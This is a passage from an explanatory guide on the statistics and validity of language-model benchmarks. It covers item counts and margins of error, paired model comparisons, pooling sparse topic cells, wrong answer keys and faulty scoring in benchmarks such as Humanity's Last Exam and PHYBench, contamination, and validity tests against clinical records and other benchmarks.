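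The formula also understates the uncertainty when items are related. If ten questions share a passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller adjusted for this on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages, and the standard error rose by a factor of 1.88, so the 2,500 items were about as informative as 700 unrelated ones. Expert-written benchmarks often also group questions around shared material. The 406 items in IndiaFinBench come from 34 documents, and Pall reports that one document supplied 63 of them.

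### Comparing two models on the same items

Most users of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. Both models answer the same items, and an item that both get right, or both get wrong, does not favour either. Only the disagreements count. Suppose two models answer 100 items:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| A wrong | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

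A leads by 6 points, and the models disagree on 30% of the items. If d is the share of disagreements and δ is the difference in scores, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √((d − δ²) / n)

Here the standard error of the paired difference is 5.4 points, which gives a margin of about 11. Ignoring the pairing and combining the two separate standard errors would give a margin of 13. Even with the smaller margin, A's lead could easily be luck.

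Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference. For right-or-wrong items that each model answers once, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With 30% disagreement, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 930 items, and a 10-point difference about 230. Turning the formula round shows what a given number of items can detect:

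| Items | Margin for one score at 50% | Difference detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | ±2.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 300 | ±5.7 points | 8.7 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 15 points |
| 43 | ±15 points | 22 points |
| 33 | ±17 points | 24 points |

A benchmark of 1,200 items can therefore detect an overall difference of 4 or 5 points, but in an average cell of 33 items it would often miss a 20-point difference.

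These figures apply when the questions are unrelated and the analyst planned a single comparison in advance. An analyst who compares two equally good models in all 36 cells, with a 5% false alarm rate in each, should expect a "significant" difference in nearly two of them.

The figures also depend on the 30% disagreement rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the variation in over 100,000 pairs of models and found that d − δ² is usually close to p(1 − p). By this rule, models that score about 50% should disagree on just over 25% of items, and models that score 80% on about 16%. But Pall's 12 models averaged 80% on IndiaFinBench and disagreed on 22.9% of items, perhaps because the strict scoring rejected some correct answers. At 80% accuracy, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 500 items under Wang's rule and about 710 at Pall's disagreement rate. Designers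 can estimate the rate for their own benchmark by counting disagreements in a pilot.

### More answers or harder items

Part of the variation comes from the models themselves, which can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers to each item reduces this part and costs computing time instead of experts' time. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 items, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to be statistically significant. With averaging, 2 to 4 points is enough. (The difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large to give an 80% chance of detecting it.)

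The number of items needed also depends on how many times a model answers each one. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items, and suggests at least 1,000 for a new benchmark, but the calculation leaves out random variation in the answers. With one answer per item and the amount of variation Miller assumes in another example, the number would be about 3,900.

Averaging repeated answers to the same items cannot remove the variation between items. In Miller's example for a single model, unlimited repeats reduce the variance by at most two-thirds, so a cell of 10 items would be no more informative than 30 items answered once.

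Very hard items don't make up for having few questions, even though they are difficult to guess. Wang agrees that one solved problem can be enough if it is an important open problem. But if nearly every model fails an item, it gives almost no information about which model is better, and once several models succeed, the usual statistics apply again. An interviewer can learn a lot from one hard question by watching how the candidate reasons, but most benchmarks record only whether the final answer was right.

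### Webb's minimum of six items

Webb's minimum of six items per curriculum area is far below the numbers above because the test had a different purpose. Webb wanted enough items to separate pupils who had mastered an area from those who had not, and asked how often two equivalent tests would put a pupil in the same group.

The calculation assumes that a single item has a reliability of 0.1, meaning that scores on two equivalent items would correlate at 0.1. A standard formula gives the reliability of six items as 6 × 0.1 / (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.4. If the pass mark is the average score, two tests with this reliability would classify about 63% of pupils the same way, compared with 50% from tossing a coin for each pupil.

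Webb notes that agreement rises to 77% if the pass mark is one standard deviation from the average, and to 88% at 1.5 standard deviations. But most pupils fall on the same side of these pass marks, so if scores follow a bell curve, even two unrelated tests would agree on about 73% and 88% of pupils, respectively.

Six items might be a reasonable minimum for a rough judgment about an area, though Webb adds that a state reporting pupils' results by area would want better agreement. Six items are far too few for ranking models. Suppose model A is truly 10 points better than model B, and on 30% of items one model is right and the other wrong. On six items, A would score higher than B only 53% of the time, tie 28% of the time and score lower 19% of the time. On 230 items, A would score higher more than 99% of the time.

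Reliability also depends on how much the test-takers differ in ability. Pupils in a state vary widely, but the models at the top of a leaderboard may be close together, which makes each item less useful for telling them apart.

### How stable KINA's ranking is

KINA, the academic knowledge benchmark with 899 items in 12 disciplines, has enough items for a fairly stable overall ranking and too few for most of its disciplines. Jin and colleagues tested the overall ranking by drawing random subsets of the items 1,000 times, keeping each discipline's share the same, and ranking the top ten models again each time. They then compared each new ranking with the original:

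| Share of items drawn | Kendall's tau | Same model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 94% |
| 70% | 0.93 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 100% |

A Kendall's tau of 0.89 means that two or three of the 45 pairs of models changed order. The 50% row is the most useful, because the difference between a model's scores on a random half and on the full set varies about as much as its score would if the designers wrote 899 new items. The 90% row is bound to show close agreement with the original ranking, because each subset contains nearly all the items used to produce it.

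Jin and colleagues conclude that gaps below about two percentage points are too small to resolve. By that limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 3.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is large enough, but Claude Opus 4.6's 1.4-point lead over GPT-5.4 is not. Wang's rule gives a margin of 3.3 points for two models that score near 50% with one answer per item. Jin and colleagues averaged four answers per item, so a two-point limit is plausible if most of the variation comes from random differences between a model's answers to the same item. Otherwise, it is optimistic.

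Within disciplines, the gap between the best and worst of the top ten models ranges from 9.83 points in science to 38.16 in sociology. The table's last column shows the margin of error for a single model with the discipline's average score, with one answer per item. Averaging four answers per item would make the margin somewhat smaller.

| Discipline | Items | Gap between best and worst | Margin for one score |
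|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 308 | 14.3 points | ±6 points |
| Science | 201 | 9.8 points | ±7 points |
| Medicine | 81 | 19.4 points | ±11 points |
| Sociology | 19 | 38.2 points | ±22 points |
| History | 13 | 30.8 points | ±24 points |
| Philosophy | 13 | 21.2 points | ±24 points |

The gap in sociology amounts to about seven items. The models' scores have a standard deviation of 11.2 points in sociology and 3.5 in science, a ratio of 3.2. Sociology has about a tenth as many items as science, so its sampling error would be about three times as large. The number of items could explain most of the difference between the two standard deviations, but it cannot explain everything in the table, since engineering has more items than science and still has a larger gap.

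Jin and colleagues acknowledge that small samples account for part of the spread, and advise treating results from fewer than 30 items as suggestive. But in their conclusion they report that the humanities and social sciences separate the leading models most. Testing this would require more sociology items, or a comparison with the same number of items in every discipline.

### What to do about thin cells

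Designers can merge thin cells, write more items, report the uncertainty, or use a statistical model that combines information from several cells.

Merging topics is the easiest option. KINA's sociology, history and philosophy items together make a group of 45, with a margin of error of about 14 points. However, merging hides real differences within the group. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37% in philosophy and 15% in history. That gap may reflect a real weakness in history or just chance, but a merged score would not show it either way. Designers should choose the groups before they see any results, because it is easy to find a grouping afterwards that favours one model.

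A benchmark with 36 cells can report scores by level, discipline and format instead of a score for every cell. If 1,200 items are spread evenly over the cells, each level and each discipline has 400 items and each format has 300. Users can then compare two models on 400 advanced items, which is a reasonable number, and every level has the same mix of formats and disciplines. Only a claim about a single cell, such as advanced multiple-choice items on drilling, depends on about 33 items.

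Writing more items is the only remedy that adds new evidence about the cell itself, but it is expensive. Jin and colleagues spent about $100,000 on KINA, or roughly $110 per item. At that price, bringing sociology up to 230 items would cost about $23,000. Putting 230 items in each of 36 cells would take 8,280 items and cost over $900,000. Most designers would do better to choose a few comparisons to support and write extra items for those.

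Any breakdown should report uncertainty, which takes almost no effort. Miller recommends reporting the number of items and the standard error with each score, along with the paired difference when comparing models. For paired differences on right-or-wrong items, Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, which performed better in small samples than the alternatives. Designers should also release each model's result on every item, because readers can't make paired comparisons from published averages. Intervals make it obvious that 38 points on 19 items is weak evidence, though they can't make up for having so few items in a cell.

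### Combining information across cells

A multilevel model estimates all the cells together and pulls each cell's score towards the language model's average, with the strongest pull on cells that have the fewest items. In a simple version, the estimate for a cell is

estimate = w × (cell score) + (1 − w) × (average score)

where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²), and τ is the standard deviation of the true scores across cells. Suppose a language model averages 50%, τ is 10 points, and the model gets two of nine items right in one cell. The standard error for nine items is about 17 points, so w is 0.26 and the estimate is 43% instead of 22%. If the model had scored 22% on 100 items, w would be 0.8 and the estimate 28%.

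*HiBayES*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a framework of this kind designed for results that fall into domains and subdomains. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it even when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points, while their rule of thumb for conventional tests is 20 to 30 per group. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also finds this partial pooling more stable than treating all groups as identical or analysing each one separately, particularly when group sizes are uneven. In the NIST report's tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, multilevel models estimated accuracy on the wider set of questions more efficiently than simpler methods.

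Pooling works well if a language model's score on one topic is a good guide to its score on another. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines 4,272 models on 56 MMLU subjects with 91 to 1,534 items each. The median correlation between two subjects was 0.916, so a model's results in law or history are a good guide to its likely score in physics.

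That correlation may be much lower among the models people most want to compare. The models in the study ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, and a very large model will usually beat a very small one in every subject. About 98% of them were community-made variants, mostly of a few base models. Ten leading models with similar overall scores could be strong in quite different subjects.

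The method can also hide a real weakness in a topic. In the example above, if the model is poor at the topic with nine items, the estimate of 43% makes it look nearly normal. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) limits the problem by pooling only among subdomains of the same domain, so a weak score in organic chemistry would move towards other chemistry scores, not law scores. Analysts still have to choose the groups and starting assumptions, and check that the software has reached a stable answer. They should publish the raw score and item count next to each pooled estimate.

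### Equal or proportional cells

With a fixed number of items, designers have to choose between precise scores for each topic and a precise overall score. Suppose a benchmark has 900 items and three topics that should count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the score. These are the margins of error if a model scores 50% on every topic:

| Items per topic | 60% topic | 30% topic | 10% topic | Overall score |
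|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 540, 270, 90 | ±4.2 | ±6.0 | ±10.3 | ±3.3 |
| Equal: 300, 300, 300 | ±5.7 | ±5.7 | ±5.7 | ±3.8 |
| At least 200: 467, 233, 200 | ±4.5 | ±6.4 | ±6.9 | ±3.4 |

Proportional cells give the most precise overall score, and an ordinary average over all items needs no reweighting. Equal cells are better for comparing models topic by topic. They nearly halve the margin of error for the smallest topic and widen the overall margin by only half a point.

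With equal cells, however, the designers have to apply the 60/30/10 weights when they calculate the overall score, because an unweighted average would count each topic as a third of it.

The last row of the table shows a compromise that suits most subject benchmarks. The designers set a minimum number of items for every topic they intend to report, then divide the remaining items in proportion to the target. In this example, the compromise reduces the smallest topic's margin by a third and adds only a tenth of a point to the overall margin. The minimum should be large enough to detect the smallest difference between models that would matter to a user. If that difference is 10 points, 200 items are slightly too few at a disagreement rate of 30% and about right at 25%.

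## What a balanced distribution cannot show about validity

Suppose a chemistry benchmark matches its blueprint exactly, has enough items on every topic, and has the same mix of formats at every level. Its designers would like to conclude that a model with a higher score has more expertise in chemistry. The balance tables support the first step of that argument, which is that the items represent the subject as the blueprint defines it. The conclusion also depends on four other premises:

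- The answer keys are correct.
- The scoring gives credit to correct answers and only to those.
- The models did not see the items, or close copies of them, during training.
- The items demand the same abilities as the work that experts in the field do.

Counting items by topic and difficulty cannot show whether a benchmark's scores are valid. An item with a wrong answer key still counts as one advanced item on electrochemistry, but wrong keys or faulty scoring make the score inaccurate even as a record of how many of these items a model can answer. If the model has already seen the items, its score may overstate how well it would do on new questions of the same kind. A model that does well on new exam questions may still do badly at actual work in the field.

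### What benchmark papers report

Many benchmark papers offer no evidence for their claims about what a score means. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed the papers to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Two experts coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a measure similar to kappa, so the review's percentages are approximate.

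Of the papers, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. The standard for this evidence was fairly low, since designers could meet it by suggesting that their benchmark captured users' intentions better than others did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The review also recorded how designers chose their items. They relied entirely on convenience sampling, taking whatever data was easy to get, in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. (The review's recommendations give 27.0% as the total, which is inconsistent with these figures.) Over half (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, in which designers define a range of tasks and deliberately choose items from it. A blueprint is a plan for doing this. Only 17.1% used any random sampling.

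Convenience sampling can leave out features of a task that no table of topics or difficulty records. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME problems would not predict how it handles the same problems with larger numbers, which language models struggle with. A table of mathematical topics would look the same for both versions.

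The review recommends random sampling or stratified sampling, which divides the subject into groups and draws items from each. It also advises designers to check every item's quality and relevance, and to include reworded versions of questions, because small changes in wording can affect a model's answers. A blueprint supplies the groups, but experts cannot draw questions at random from a subject, since nobody has a list of all possible questions. They could instead draw syllabus sections or real users' queries at random and write a question for each, which would stop them from always choosing the parts of a topic they like best.

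### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Specialists wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and other experts reviewed them. But the reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025), and many of the questions are too hard to check in that time. Outside auditors, whom Phan and colleagues cite, later concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

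In response, the benchmark's organisers published their own estimates of how often experts disagreed with the answers. The rate was 15.4% overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. An expert who disagrees with an answer may be mistaken, but even 15.4% is large for a benchmark on which leading models may be only a few points apart. The organisers also planned HLE-Rolling, a version that they would keep updating.

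Wrong keys limit the score a model can reach, and this limit can differ between topics. If 18% of the keys in biology and 5% of those in mathematics were wrong, a model that knew every answer would score 82% in biology and 95% in mathematics. It would appear weaker in biology even though it isn't. Wrong keys also shrink real differences between models. Two models that know 90% and 80% of the answers in biology would score about 74% and 66%.

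Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Experts judged each question and answer, and several language models attempted each question eight times to see whether they reached the reference answer. After this review, 668 items needed no change. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to the flawed items that seemed repairable, and a further group settled on the final versions, producing 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

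One corrected item concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was below 1, because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The reference answer is now exactly 1, which is the theoretical rate.

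Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only an answer's explanation, which does not affect scores. The table shows results for five of the seven models on text-only items. "Changed items" are those where the revision changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
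| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gains on all items are about a quarter of the gains on the changed ones, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the text-only items had a new question or answer. The seven models kept the same order on the full set, but on the changed items GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Some of the gain may come from the method, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as supporting evidence when they looked for errors and chose repairs. This could have moved some answer keys towards what models tend to answer.

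Correcting the answer keys can also upset the balance of topics. Zhai and colleagues repaired items only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually determine the right answer. In engineering, the humanities and social science, the experts could not confirm or reject the answers to about three-quarters of the items that failed the first check. Anyone who keeps only the verified and revised items should therefore recount the items in each subject.

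### Which items get audited

Auditors often save time by checking only the items that models fail, which can favour the model whose failures they check. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6-Sol got wrong on every attempt. The physicists excluded 86 of the 202 questions as flawed, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

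GPT-5.6-Sol's percentage score rose after the audit because the benchmark had shrunk from 202 questions to 116. The model scored the equivalent of about 96 correct answers before the audit and 91 afterwards. The corrected score is still a better estimate of how the model does on sound questions, but nobody checked the questions it had apparently answered correctly, and some of those may also be flawed.

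The selection may have affected the comparison with other models too. Claude Fable 5 was almost level with GPT-5.6-Sol before the audit and three points behind afterwards. Its total fell from about 95 correct answers to 88, perhaps because it had received credit for some of the excluded questions. Random variation between runs could also explain a difference of this size.

*From Small to Large* (2026) used a broader selection of medical questions for an audit in which a language model checked 612 answer keys. The questions were 445 on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models missed, and 60 chosen at random from those that all 12 answered correctly. The auditing model saw the key but not the other models' answers, and a second reviewer had to try to defend each key the model rejected. Together, they rejected or questioned 125 keys.

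Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three points and left the ranking unchanged, except for separating two models that had been tied. Together with the results for Humanity's Last Exam, this suggests that wrong answer keys often distort claims about models' capability more than claims about which model is best. The evidence on the medical questions is weaker, though, because no clinician had reviewed the model's verdicts.

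The medical audit also supports *NOVA-63*'s use of popular wrong answers as a warning sign. On 94 of the questions that none of the 12 models got right, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. The auditors found fault with the answer key for 59 of those questions.

Ideally, the people who audit a benchmark should have had no part in writing it. The experts who reviewed the hardest and easiest items in *BioEVAL* came from the institutions that contributed the questions, and may have known who wrote which item. They still recommended changing or removing most of the hardest items, so reluctance to criticise colleagues can't have had a very large effect.

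### Scoring that rejects correct answers

A benchmark can mark correct answers wrong even when its answer key is correct. One question in PHYBench, a physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of weight P resting on top. The reference answer is √6P/18. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but received no credit because the scoring software compares how expressions are written.

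Ansari and colleagues removed 13 of the 100 PHYBench questions they used and had a language model judge whether answers were equivalent to the reference. These are the scores before and after:

| Model | Original scoring, 100 questions | Corrected, 87 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

Removing 13 questions could have raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score to 30.5% at most, so nearly all of the increase came from the new scoring. GPT-5.6-Sol was 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in the original scores, but with the corrected scores, the three models are too close to rank on 87 questions. The original ranking may have reflected which models happened to write their formulas in the expected form.

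The same problem may be a large part of why scores are low on CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges. GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3% on the full set of 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues gave it 56 of them with the wording unchanged, and it scored 82.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the official solutions were unavailable and the physicists had to derive their own. But leaving out 14 challenges cannot explain the whole 50-point gap. Even if the model had failed all 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set.

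Scoring can also err in a model's favour. This may have happened in *PetroBench*, where LLM judges gave models' short answers higher marks than they gave the human-written reference answers. An expert can find both kinds of error by marking a random sample of answers by hand, including some that the software accepted.

### Questions that models have already seen

Contamination means that a benchmark's items, or material very close to them, are in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, spread evenly over all topics and difficulty levels. It would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, although the balance of the items would be the same as before.

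*Measuring what Matters* concludes that contamination has likely contributed to the rise in scores over time on GSM8K, a widely used arithmetic benchmark. It cites tests in which models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. A table of topics and difficulty could not have revealed this, because it would be much the same for both sets. The comparison depends on the new questions being no harder than the old ones, which designers can check by giving both sets to people.

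Unlike a topic count, contamination depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Freiesleben lists independence between the test items and the test-takers as one of the statistical conditions for a valid test. A benchmark can meet this condition for a model trained before the benchmark was published and fail it for one trained a year later. Scores can also become inflated even if no test items enter the training data, because developers gradually adopt the training methods that do best on popular benchmarks.

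Having experts write new questions reduces the risk at first that models have already trained on them, but it does not help after the benchmark is published, and experts may adapt textbook problems that are already online. *Measuring what Matters* recommends testing for this contamination, keeping some items private, and adding a canary string, which is a unique piece of text that makes copies of the benchmark easy to find in training data.

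A balance table helps designers choose the private items, since the public and private sets need the same mix of topics, levels and formats for a fair comparison. Both sets also need to be fairly large. With 500 items in each and accuracy of about 70%, the difference between a model's two scores has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. If the model in the example above had memorised a fifth of the public items, the difference would be about 8 points and the designers would probably notice it, but they could easily miss the effect if it had memorised only a tenth.

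### The dispute over content evidence

Specialists in educational and psychological testing disagree about whether evidence about a test's items counts as evidence of validity. Alaa and colleagues recount that the view that took shape in the 1950s recognised three types of validity: content, construct and criterion. Criterion validity is how well scores predict or correlate with an outside result, such as a later diagnosis. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that construct validity includes the other two. On that view, as in the Standards, researchers validate an interpretation of scores.

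Messick's objection to content validity follows from this. Experts can judge whether the items represent a subject before anyone has taken the test, so their judgment can't show what the scores mean. For example, if one class has memorised the answers to a chemistry exam and another has not, the exam represents chemistry equally well for both, but the same mark means something different in each class.

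Stephen Sireci, who later defended the term "content validity" in the paper with Faulkner-Bond, answered in 1998 that rejecting the term had led people to neglect whether items represent their subject. Sireci accepted that content evidence cannot validate a test by itself, but considered it a basic requirement for any test. If a chemistry exam has no questions on reactions, other evidence cannot make its scores a good measure of chemistry as a whole.

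Michael Kane, another testing specialist, treats validation as an argument in which each step from the score to the conclusion needs its own support. One step is generalization, from performance on these items to performance on all items of the same kind. Freiesleben places representative sampling at this step of Kane's framework. Content evidence therefore supports part of the argument for what a score means, but later steps need other evidence.

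The two sides disagree about the word, but neither holds that content evidence is sufficient. Kane's distinction between observable attributes and theoretical constructs matters more for benchmark designers. The claim that a model can answer about 70% of the questions on a chemistry syllabus is about an observable attribute, and a well-sampled benchmark can support it if the answer keys and scoring are sound and the model has not seen the items. The claim that the model reasons like a chemist is about a theoretical construct, and it needs evidence of how the scores relate to other things.

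### Testing a benchmark against clinical work

In medicine, researchers can get such evidence unusually directly, because hospitals record what doctors decided. Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers should use these records to test medical benchmarks before relying on them. They tried this with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam.

They converted the correct answer to each question, a drug or a diagnosis, to a standard medical code. They then searched the records of a large academic hospital for ten patient notes in which a doctor's assessment and plan included the same drug or diagnosis. This paired each exam question with ten real decisions that seemed to need the same knowledge.

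The table gives each model's accuracy on MedQA and on the real cases. The last column gives accuracy on only the real cases that matched questions the model had answered correctly.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases after a correct MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
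| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

A correct MedQA answer raised the chance of getting a matching real case right by only 1 to 14 points. If MedQA measured knowledge that models could apply in practice, the last column would be close to 100%. Alaa and colleagues describe a modest correlation between exam and real-case performance, but across the seven models in the table the correlation is about −0.06. Llama 3, for example, ranked second to last on MedQA but first on the real cases.

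These results show that a good MedQA score was a poor guide to performance on this task, but the reason is less clear. GPT-4's score was lowered because it often gave no answer to the real cases, but the correlation is still only 0.18 when GPT-4 is excluded. Only the exam provides answer options. A doctor's note may also mention a diagnosis for reasons largely unrelated to the exam question, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that matching on the answer may not be the best way to find similar cases. Seven models are too few for a precise correlation, and all of them are now old.

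Designers in other fields could run a similar test if they have records of expert decisions. For a petroleum benchmark, these might be engineers' diagnoses of well problems. The main difficulty is getting the records, because companies and hospitals rarely share them. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run the tests themselves and publish only the results, which would make it possible to rank benchmarks on a leaderboard, as models are now.

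### A theory of how abilities are related

Many subjects have no obvious real-world result to compare with a score. For these subjects, designers could use the theory that Freiesleben wants them to set out before building a test. This theory is a nomological network, an idea that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. The network describes how an ability relates to specific tasks and to other abilities. It defines the ability and predicts which test scores should correlate.

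Freiesleben sets out four steps. First, researchers define the network. Second, they build a benchmark for each task in it and check that the items represent the task and that different benchmarks for the same task agree. Third, they combine the task scores into a score for the ability and test whether it correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts. If the score does not, they revise the benchmarks or the theory.

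For reasoning, Freiesleben uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human mental abilities. In this theory, reasoning includes tasks such as continuing sequences and solving logical puzzles, and people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. A model that scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory would conflict with the theory.

The argument is conceptual and includes no experiment. Its last step is the hardest, because a failed prediction can mean either that the benchmark is poor or that the theory is wrong for language models, whose abilities need not be related in the same way as people's. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. But if researchers can always blame the benchmark, they never really test the theory.

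The method also requires more than most expert-written benchmarks need. A designer who claims only that a model can answer questions from a geology syllabus does not have to say how geology relates to working memory. But even a small network could be useful for stronger claims. If a benchmark is supposed to measure geological interpretation, its scores should correlate more strongly with skill at reading seismic images than with recall of mineral names.

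### Comparing 56 benchmarks with one another

Psychologists call it convergent evidence when a test correlates strongly with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence when it correlates less with tests of different abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of evidence in 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities such as knowledge, reasoning and summarization, and 39 about safety. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks and labeled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure. After excluding four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, they compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

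Capability benchmarks with the same label generally ranked models similarly, but those with different labels often agreed just as well, except for summarization. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark therefore didn't clearly show anything different from a high score on a "knowledge" benchmark. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, perhaps because terms such as "bias" cover several different things.

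Desai and colleagues also analyzed answers to individual items with the one-parameter model from item response theory. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers, first using one ability value per model for both benchmarks and then using a separate value for each benchmark. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
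|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

If knowledge and reasoning were clearly different abilities, separate values should help most when a pair includes one benchmark of each kind. Instead, they helped slightly more when both benchmarks tested reasoning. The last row shows that the method can detect a real difference. Models that do well on refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model turns down harmful requests, tend to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones.

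The way a benchmark is scored can affect how it ranks models more than the concept it is meant to measure. Desai and colleagues found that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with an LLM judge and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted similar rankings. Two benchmarks could therefore rank models alike because both use LLM judges, and their designers might mistake this agreement for evidence that both measure the same concept.

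Comparing model rankings across benchmarks can also show that a benchmark measures something other than its intended subject. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct choice is that the question cannot be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons poorly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

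The lack of separation between knowledge and reasoning, like the correlations between MMLU subjects, may partly reflect the wide range of models. The open ones had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

A designer can run a small version of this test on a new benchmark. For example, the designer of a petroleum benchmark could give the same models a second petroleum benchmark and a law benchmark, with all three in multiple-choice format so that format differences don't affect the comparison. If the new benchmark's ranking of the models is no closer to the second petroleum benchmark's ranking than to the law benchmark's, its scores may mostly reflect general ability. The balance table would still be accurate, but presenting the scores as a measure of petroleum expertise would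 be misleading.

### Why content checks still come first

Content checks need fewer resources than these tests. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips to collect their data, although designers who reuse it can test a new benchmark with much less computing time. Alaa and colleagues needed access to hospital records. Counting items against a syllabus requires neither, so designers can do it before they look at correlations, as in Freiesleben's four steps.

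Content checks can also find faults that correlations would miss. Models that do well in one subject usually do well in others, so a chemistry benchmark with no electrochemistry would probably rank models almost exactly as a complete one would. It could pass every test of convergent validity, but a topic count would reveal the gap.

Alaa and colleagues checked MedQA in this way. They sorted exam questions and hospital notes into 15 types of clinical situation, such as making a diagnosis or managing treatment, and used software to count the medical concepts in each question and note. MedQA covered a range of situations but had disproportionately many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Its case descriptions also contained far fewer concepts than real notes, because exam writers leave out irrelevant details.

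These findings may explain the poor match with real cases, since irrelevant information can distract models. They also show what to change, which a low correlation does not. Designers could add treatment questions and longer cases that include details a doctor would have to ignore.

The MedQA check was informative because its target came from clinical work. If Alaa and colleagues had compared MedQA with the licensing exam's blueprint, the benchmark might have looked well balanced, since its questions come from that exam.
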